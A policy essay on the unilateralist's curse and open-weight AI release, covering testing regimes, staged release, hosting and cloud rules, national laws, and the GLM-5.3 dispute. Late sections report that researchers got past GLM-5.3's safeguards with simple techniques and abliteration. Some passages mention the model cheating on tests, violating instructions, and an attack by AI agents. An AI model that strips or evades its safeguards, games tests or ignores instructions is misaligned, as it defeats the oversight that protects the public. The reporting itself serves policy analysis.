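Suppose nine of the ten developers agree to test their models for twelve months and then publish only if most of the nine think publishing would do more good than harm. The tenth decides for itself. The agreement's value depends heavily on which developer refuses to join.

| Arrangement | Chance that somebody publishes a model worth −1 | Chance that somebody publishes a model worth −3 | Average wait for a model that all ten plan to publish |
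|---|---|---|---|
| All ten decide alone | 82% | 1.3% | 1.1 months |
| Nine agree, and the tenth is typical | 16% | 0.1% | 6 months |
| Nine agree, and the tenth is the keenest | 82% | 1.3% | 1.1 months |
| All ten agree | under 1% | almost 0% | 12 months |

If the tenth developer is typical, the agreement prevents most harmful releases and makes the average wait more than five times as long. But a company that refuses to join is probably unusually keen to publish. If it is the keenest of all, the other nine gain nothing from their agreement. Persuading only that company would reduce the chance of a release worth −1 from 82% to 49% and double the average wait to 2.2 months.

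These figures assume that all ten developers have equally good models at the same time. If they don't, an agreement can help even when the tenth publishes without testing. Suppose the times at which the ten reach research capability have a standard deviation of two months. On average, the leader gets there about three months before a typical developer. If the nine hold back and the tenth is typical, the public gets the capability about three months later than if the leader had published at once. The delay may be longer because the tenth can't learn from the others' weights.

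Testing by the nine can also protect people from the tenth developer's model. If they find that models at this level can break into hospital software, they can warn the hospitals. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai did something similar in August 2026. Before it published GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems.

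The agreement among nine developers can't make the tenth developer's model safe, and one unsafe model is enough to cause a harm that only has to happen once. It may not reduce fraud much either, because criminals can switch to the tenth model. The tenth developer also gains customers while its rivals wait, so the nine will be tempted to abandon the agreement. Still, a government or a group of large customers would have only one company left to persuade.

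Something similar began in July 2025, when OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. Transformer reported that within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, though they may have tested them privately. Because OpenAI released its model too, the episode is better evidence that developers lack a common standard than that a holdout defeated an attempt to withhold a model.

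### What each measure changes

A measure taken at or near release can change how many actors can do harm, how much their judgments vary, how much harm one act does, or how much time the rest of the world has to prepare.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | The spread of developers' judgments, and the number of deciders if a reviewer can refuse |
| Staged or delayed release | The time available |
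| Data filtering and durable safeguards | The harm that one act does |
| Rules for hosting platforms | The time available |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The number of holders able to act |

### Testing open and closed models alike

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, undergo mandatory safety testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model reliably does what people intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and argued that testing should determine whether they are more dangerous.

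Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the labs' views about safety are genuine, but that cheaper open-weight rivals leave companies like Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable. That is a good reason to have somebody else design the tests, but not to do without them, since a test applied equally to closed models could also delay Anthropic's own releases.

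Good tests would bring developers' estimates closer to the truth. If testing halved the standard deviation of their errors, the even-odds value for ten developers would move from −1.50 to −0.75. Reducing the number of developers from ten to three would have about the same effect.

Testers of an open-weight model need to consider what holders could turn it into, as well as how it behaves at release. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend retraining a model to cause harm before deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and, according to Transformer, concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. Zhang, summarizing the same work, writes that publishing gpt-oss could add new capabilities relevant to biological weapons. Both accounts can be true, and while the tests can estimate the added danger, someone still has to decide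 how much is acceptable.

A perfect test record doesn't rule out serious misuse after release. If 10,000 people try a model and none of them does anything seriously harmful with it, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate of serious misuse at anywhere up to 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, if a million people then download the model, 300 could seriously misuse it. The number could be higher still, because the people who download it may be less well behaved than those in the trial.

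Testing is more effective if a reviewer can refuse a release, because a harmful release then requires both a developer and the reviewer to be overoptimistic. If one reviewer judges as well as a typical developer and decides once for all ten, the chance of a release worth −1 falls from 82% to 13%. But the reviewer would also wrongly block a release worth +1 about 16% of the time, whereas ten developers deciding alone would almost never all hold it back.

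Zhang writes that government bodies have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for it. A developer may adopt a policy of withholding models above some level of danger, but that policy does not bind its competitors.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can first give a model to a few outside testers, then offer it as a service on its own computers, and publish the weights only if nothing goes badly wrong. Before publishing the weights, it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary. Because publication is irreversible, the developer leaves that decision until it has learned what it can from the earlier stages.

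In an article for Transformer, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness along these lines, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. This keeps many of the benefits for researchers, but every recipient could leak them. If 20 organisations received the weights and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. With 200 organisations it would be 87%.

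Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba recently released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, although Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. If the company keeps withholding the weights, people outside it will depend on its servers for the full model. Alibaba can still change its mind, which it couldn't have done after publishing them.

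The extra time lasts only until another developer publishes something comparable. Staging is therefore most useful when a developer has a clear lead or when its closest rivals also release in stages.

### Filtering and safeguards that survive modification

Filtering the training data is still the safeguard that holders find hardest to remove. Bengio and colleagues also call for better ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous abilities after training, and for tests of whether holders can easily teach it those abilities again.

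Unlearning has a mixed record so far. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge in Transformer that researchers have criticised such methods for weakening useful abilities or failing to prevent circumvention, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them. Anthropic mentions its recent work with AE Studio on modular training as another promising approach. Both approaches are still being researched, and no developer can yet promise that a safeguard will withstand a holder determined to get around it.

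Some Chinese developers have begun to reduce dangerous abilities in their models before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive hacking material out of the training data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

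A safeguard lasts only if it can stop the most capable holder who wants to remove it. If only one person in a thousand had the skill to remove it, a group of 5,000 would still contain about five of them, and any one could upload the modified model for everybody else. Making removal harder would only delay that upload, unless removal became too difficult or expensive for everyone willing to try.

A safeguard that holds can be worth more than a large reduction in the number of holders. In the basic model, 5,000 holders facing an initiative worth −3 cause an expected loss of about 3. Removing 90% of them would reduce the loss to about 1.5. Halving the harm the initiative can do would have the same effect, even with all 5,000 holders still able to act.

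Because filtering suits biological weapons much better than AI research, it may make a catastrophe less likely after release without making self-improvement any harder.

### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform could refuse to publish a large model without test results, or take down copies whose safeguards someone has removed. The first rule would be stronger because copies spread so easily that a platform that waits for complaints would usually act too late. If each person who downloads a model has a 1% chance of posting it elsewhere, there is an even chance that another copy exists after 69 downloads, and a more than 99% chance after 500.

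Rules for platforms would probably work best for the largest models, because few sites want to store and serve files of more than a terabyte for free, and people are less likely to keep spare copies at home. Such rules would do little to stop a determined developer, which could use its own servers or file-sharing networks instead. But they could delay the spread of modified copies. Bengio and colleagues recommend tools for tracing where harmful models came from, which would help platforms recognise those copies.

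### Cloud providers

Cloud providers can act even after somebody has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious candidate because, although the weights can be copied without limit, rented chips stay in a building whose owner can switch them off.

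A provider could verify the identity of anyone who rents many chips and ask how they plan to use them. If this reduced the number of holders able to run a dangerous project from 5,000 to 50, the even-odds value would move from −3.64 to −2.20. But the check would have to suit the danger. A rule for customers who rent at least a thousand chips might catch an attempt at self-improvement but would miss somebody running a single copy of Kimi K3, which needs about 18 chips. Customers could also divide their work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information.

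The measures now under way have a narrower purpose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November about a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. These measures could reduce the number of developers able to train a leading open-weight model, but they would not, for example, stop an American or European holder of such a model from renting chips to misuse it.

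### National laws and the most permissive country

Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to existing laws if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. National laws often fail this test, because even if everyone defers to them, the curse recurs among nations and the most permissive one decides.

Suppose the ten developers are split evenly between two countries, and each country can appoint a reviewer to make one decision for all five of its developers. Each reviewer's judgment is as good as a typical developer's.

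| Who reviews releases | Chance that somebody publishes a model worth −1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 82% |
| One of the two countries | 62% |
| Both countries, separately | 18% |
| One reviewer for both countries | 13% |

Most of the benefit comes when the second country joins. A single international reviewer would be little better than two separate national ones, so the countries needn't agree on every detail. But if only one country reviews releases and its developers can publish from the other, the chance returns to 82%.

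Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. It thinks this may be possible because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes furthest towards treating open and closed models alike. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". It presumes a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the developers publish the weights.

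A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to it.

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before they publish a model. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

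### The United States

American policy is voluntary and mostly aimed at closed models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to create a framework under which developers can let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House officials told the leading American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing under the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption more generally.

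*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, instead emphasises that American open-weight models are exempt. It says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though exempt models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. The reports are compatible if the framework leaves out all open-weight models, but outsiders can't check this because the White House doesn't intend to publish the framework.

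A practical argument for the exemption is that the United States can't easily get a Chinese company to submit a model to a voluntary test. But American officials could download the published weights and test them without asking. They would learn about any danger too late to prevent the release, but perhaps early enough to warn people who could defend themselves.

Several members of Congress want to go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could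 release the model.

That bill acts at the right moment for open weights, but a company beyond the reach of American law could ignore it. Gottheimer has also proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from government devices. This might protect the devices, but everyone else could still get the models.

Other proposals fit open weights less well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gives its weights away might never earn that much from them. If the bill did cover such a company, the company could not comply, because it cannot shut down other people's copies.

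Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress. Outside evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and its models. The government could block a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model would foreseeably be dangerous in the near future. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control.

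For open weights, the government would have to win that case before publication, using a forecast of what strangers might do. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft also covers only the largest developers, those that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model and not be covered, so the framework falls short of Anthropic's July principle that all sufficiently capable models should face testing.

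OpenAI and some senators have also called for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wants requirements based on a model's capabilities, including an evaluation the model must pass before deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. These are all still proposals, and the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, may write their own.

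### China

China may have more influence than any other country over which open-weight models the world gets. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for security and control, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover the weights of some advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. The training threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Reports differ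 on whether the controls would apply only to models trained on data that China considers important.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that open-source exports could get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. If officials granted every licence without examining the model, the controls would change little. If they examined the strongest models first, China would have the second reviewer in the two-country example.

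Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Ding and Anderson link Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights, and the reduced hacking abilities of the Tencent and Moonshot models, to the government's signals. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, and they could reverse course if the final rules are mild. But if China's leading developers keep their strongest weights private, the developer most willing to release will probably have a weaker model. The lag would then grow without an agreement among all ten.

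## The case for many independent actors

Most measures for controlling release would leave fewer people able to act alone, which opponents think could make the world less safe. Independent people have often been right when the authorities were wrong, and a few companies holding the best AI would be powerful, hard to check and liable to make the same mistakes.

### What mavericks have achieved

Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical objection to their own principle of conformity. They aren't sure the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, since much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. It seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun. In the 2013 version of the paper, they admit that this is embarrassing for their argument.

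People may overrate the record of acting alone because they remember the successful mavericks, who may have been rarer than the failed ones but more spectacular. Bostrom and colleagues also offer two explanations in case acting alone really has done more good than harm.

Independent action may have turned out well in the past because the curse offset an opposite bias. If scholars used to defer far too much to authority, a tendency to act too readily would have brought them closer to the right balance. Another possible explanation is luck, since even an irrationally confident gambler sometimes wins. Luck shouldn't last through thousands of separate bets, but these may really have been one bet, on science and innovation, that many people joined at different times.

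The explanations lead to different advice. If mavericks were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference persists, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and being first.

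Even if deference persists, it would offset much less of the curse among thousands of holders than in a small group, because a general tendency to be cautious protects a large group far less.

*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that the pressures against acting alone are still strong. People conform, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters. Above all, it is hard to work out a better way of doing anything. A general principle of conformity would slow progress further. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. Anyone who wants others to hold back should therefore point to a specific harm.

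That last demand is reasonable. But the pressures described in the essay would have less effect on holders of open-weight models. An anonymous holder doesn't risk losing a job or a friend, and a research-capable model would make it much easier to work out new ways of doing things. The exception for weapons also depends on people recognising what is dangerous, and AI researchers disagree widely about the dangers of AI.

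The essay's examples are Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, and they could have stopped if he had been wrong. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from persecution and slavery, and a mistake would have harmed relatively few people. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. He departed from procedure to avoid starting something irreversible, so his case supports caution at least as well as it supports independent action.

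Other astronomers could have corrected any errors in Galileo's ideas, even though the ideas couldn't be unpublished. The irreversible cases that Bostrom and colleagues describe are less reassuring. Austin's rabbits did lasting damage, and it is still hard to say whether publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb was a mistake.

A few large successes can outweigh many failures only if the harm from each failure is limited. If nine unilateral acts each do 1 unit of harm and a tenth act does 20 units of good, the total is +11. If one of the nine failures does 100 units of harm instead, the total is −88. History is a poor guide to losses of that kind because no one would survive the worst of them to record what happened.

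One reader of the essay commented that acting alone may be good until it suddenly isn't, because technology is entering a different phase. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. That is a good reason to distrust vague warnings, but it doesn't show that any particular technology is safe.

### Whose agreement counts

Conformity also helps powerful groups stay powerful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Everyone else is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best, even if the others disagree. If the bosses believe they serve the common good, they could sincerely follow the principle of conformity and keep the cartel together.

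An agreement among five AI labs could be a sensible precaution, a cartel or both. Either way, customers would have less choice and face more secrecy. Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest argument for open models is the need to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

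Daniel Ellsberg's case is more troubling for the principle, because many people admire what he did. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would not serve the common good. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those colleagues, he would have had to stay silent. The American public and opponents of the war might have voted differently, but the vote would not have included them because they didn't have the papers and so couldn't leak them.

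Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the deciding group could include people who are affected but unable to act. This is difficult when the decision concerns a secret. If a few experts know how to make HIV spread through the air, they can't explain the method to the public and then ask whether to publish it. They could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the method.

Insiders may not be good at imagining what the public thinks. People who think nobody should build powerful AI seldom join the companies building it, just as people who object to a war seldom help plan it. AI staff could therefore sincerely imagine a public that agrees with them when it doesn't.

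The argument that more people should have a say also counts against unilateral release. A holder who publishes a dangerous model decides for eight billion people without asking them, as does a lab that keeps an important fact secret. Letting each of 5,000 holders decide alone hardly addresses this problem, and a law or another public procedure would address it better.

Ellsberg also gave the public information about its government, not a new means of causing harm. Lab employees could reveal a failed safety test or a reckless experiment without publishing model weights. Legal protection for whistleblowers would therefore answer much of this objection.

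It wouldn't prevent a company from becoming too powerful through AI that nobody else has. Open weights do spread that power, though less than the number of holders suggests, because only those with large data centres can use the models at scale. Someone who expects governments to side with the leading companies, or to want the power for themselves, may still prefer to spread it and accept a higher risk of catastrophe. The model of the curse can't show that this preference is wrong.

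### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block an initiative. A rehearsal can't go ahead if one cast member stays at home, and some treaties take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. Bostrom and colleagues note that these cases are mathematically the same as the original, with the sign reversed. If any of five gatekeepers can block an initiative worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one does. With 5,000 gatekeepers, even an initiative worth +3 almost never goes ahead.

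Safety research can face the same problem. Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings, and only the developer of a closed model can provide them. A project there might need approval from the lawyers, the security team and the people responsible for revenue. In the basic model, if each judges independently, all three approve a project worth +1 only 60% of the time. If four other labs could also do the work, the chance that nobody does it would fall from 40% to about 1%.

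The next table shows how internal approvals and the number of organisations affect both kinds of mistake.

| Who can carry out the project | Chance that nobody carries out a project worth +1 | Chance that somebody carries out a project worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, one approval needed | 16% | 16% |
| One lab, three approvals needed | 40% | 0.4% |
| Five labs, one approval needed in each | 0.01% | 58% |
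| Five labs, three approvals needed in each | 1% | 2% |
| 5,000 organisations, three approvals needed in each | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Several independent labs with strict internal checks do well on both counts. Thousands of organisations with the same checks would still carry out mildly harmful projects, but very rarely the worst ones. The chance that at least one of them would carry out a project worth −3 is about 0.001% if each requires three approvals, compared with 99.9% if each requires only one. The lower figure assumes that the three approvers judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. Most individual holders don't need anyone's approval.

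So the reverse curse is a stronger argument for having several independent labs and research institutes than for having thousands of holders. Labs can also give outside researchers and defenders special access without publishing anything. But a lab that decides who gets access may refuse people who would expose its mistakes. Letting an independent body grant some access would make that less likely.

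### Mistakes that every lab makes

The five leading labs compete for the same employees and customers, learn from the same research and lose money if their products turn out to be unsafe. If all five conclude that a training method is safe, their agreement may not be much stronger evidence than one lab's opinion.

Correlated errors, which seemed helpful earlier because they make an unusually reckless actor less likely, also make an unusually perceptive critic less likely. As with the curse, one person who sees things differently is enough to change the outcome, but a critic who finds a mistake helps everyone. If each outsider independently has a 1% chance of noticing a mistake that all the labs have missed, the chance that at least one notices it is about 5% with five outsiders and 99% with 500.

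Open weights make this kind of checking easier. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Anthropic and the security company Irregular all tested it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Irregular's tests the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated instructions. None of the testers needed Z.ai's permission. METR, by contrast, depended on Anthropic for its evidence about the company's research, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence before publication.

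Finding a fault in an open-weight model doesn't repair it, though, because anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

Extra actors help only if they think differently from the labs. Thousands of people using the same model may miss the same things, and a model trained on a leading lab's outputs may miss some of what that lab misses. Fifty researchers with different methods could be more useful critics than 5,000 people using one model.

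Critics usually don't need to take the disputed step themselves. A reader of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* suggests that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", much as Bostrom and colleagues advise. The same reader describes a method associated with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which a conclusion shared by forecasters who don't usually agree is given more confidence than any of them has in it. This works only if the forecasters have thought for themselves. The reader worries that pressure to act together will also discourage people from thinking differently, and that is a drawback of the principle.

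Critics sometimes have to demonstrate an alternative as well as argue for it. If every lab neglected a safer way to build AI, an outsider might need a capable model to show that the method works. An older or less dangerous open-weight model would often be enough, but perhaps not if the method mattered only for the most advanced systems.

### The July letter on open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

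Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. Such restrictions seemed a real possibility at the time. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of American technology.

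The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Open models let many teams look for weaknesses and repair them. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

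The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, but the comparison is only partly convincing. A volunteer who finds a flaw in an open-source program can read the code, fix the faulty line and offer the fix to everyone. Discovering that a model behaves badly doesn't show which of its billions of weights to change.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many other signatories host them or build products on them. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

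The signatories' best example comes from Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it first tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards could not identify the company's work as defensive. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", he said. The interview appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

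GLM-5.2 wasn't among the strongest models at the time. AISI, the British institute that measured the lag in hacking skills, found that on longer exercises GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model about seven months older. Hugging Face needed a model that would comply with its requests more than it needed the most capable one. The case is strong evidence for keeping some good open-weight models available to defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing each new capability as soon as possible. If the labs had approved Hugging Face for unrestricted access before the attack, a closed model might have worked too.

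### Does wider access help attackers or defenders?

Amodei replied to the letter within days, in a statement Anthropic published. He agreed with much of it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate businesses are rarely the attackers. But he rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite at least as likely.

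His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials. He argues that defending against the virus would take years in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

Software is easier to defend than people are to protect from disease, because one correction can protect everyone who installs it. A vaccine also begins with one discovery, but people then have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others, and an attacker can act before they finish.

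Even in software, attackers have an advantage because they may need only one flaw. If a program has 50 exploitable flaws and its owners have a 90% chance of fixing each one, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one remains. If they have a 99% chance of fixing each one, the chance is still 39%.

Defenders could benefit if they use the same model as attackers. Both sides will tend to find the same flaws, so owners who search first can remove most of what an attacker would find. Flaws the model misses will remain, but an attacker who relies on that model will probably miss them too. This protection depends on owners fixing what they find, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing found flaws faster than people could fix them.

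### GLM-5.3

Both sides gained new evidence when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the model under a permissive licence after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. In a common compressed format, its weights fill 160 gigabytes, so three H100 chips could hold them with some room left for the text it is processing. Many more people could run it than K3.

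Z.ai's case for publication resembled the July letter. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to those chosen by a few closed labs. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own count, the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. The company rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity.

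On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

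*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56 of 410. This difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

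In another experiment, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack, which took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention. The model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Since developers usually publish a fix when they disclose a flaw, an attack like this mainly threatens the many people who are slow to update.

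Anthropic's researchers also edited the weights of Z.ai's model to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration, and the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but Baptista and Chen report that critics think such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can alter the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, so the comparison between the two models is as much about openness as about how carefully each company trained its model.

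Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent tests. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own 17 September assessment, and Irregular also found serious hacking ability when it tested the model in October.

In October, the dispute became one between Amodei and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wants the United States to develop more open models. The evidence on GLM-5.3 can't settle it yet. Anthropic measured what attackers could do with the model and Z.ai counted the flaws defenders could find with it, but neither measured how many attacks it would cause or prevent. To estimate this, researchers would need to track how quickly owners fix the flaws and how often criminals exploit them first.

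The release dates support a compromise in which defenders get early access and open weights follow. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills that many more people could use. Nobody had planned the two releases as a single policy.

### When more holders make the world safer

A hypothetical example can show why the two sides disagree. Suppose each of 5,000 holders uses a model to do good worth 1 unit to society, for a total benefit of 5,000. Each holder also has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 100,000 units of harm. The chance that at least one holder causes the disaster is 39%, so the expected loss is about 39,000. Publishing the model would then be a serious mistake, but changing any one feature of the disaster would reverse that conclusion.

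| What is different about the disaster | Expected loss | Is publication worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39,000 | No |
| People can stop and undo it after 5% of the damage | 2,000 | Yes |
| Defenders prevent 90% of the damage | 3,900 | Yes |
| At least three holders must independently contribute | 1,400 | Yes |

People can ignore a mistaken criticism of a lab and stop most safety experiments that fail, and one error in either rarely hurts everyone. More independent actors are valuable for this kind of work, and a norm of conformity would do harm.

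A model that finds software flaws is harder to judge because nobody can recall it, but defenders can use it too, and most attacks harm a limited number of victims. More holders could make the world safer if software owners fix flaws quickly, especially if trusted defenders get the model first. Still, one attack on a system that everyone depends on could do more harm than a great deal of ordinary defensive work prevents.

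Help with making a pandemic virus is the worst case on all three questions, because one person might be enough to cause an outbreak, the outbreak would be irreversible and the defence would take years. Good intentions among the other 4,999 holders would help very little.

A discovery that makes self-improving AI much easier is also irreversible, and nobody has a reliable defence against what might follow. But as long as using it takes a large data centre, only a few holders could do the most damage with it, so the risk would grow more slowly than the number of holders. That would change if the computing power required fell far enough.

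A research-capable model could help with all of these, and a developer that publishes the weights can't choose which ones people pursue. Filtering the training data might remove much of the model's knowledge of viruses, but the skills needed to make AI safer are largely the same as those needed to make it more powerful, and nobody yet knows how to publish a model that can do one but not the other.
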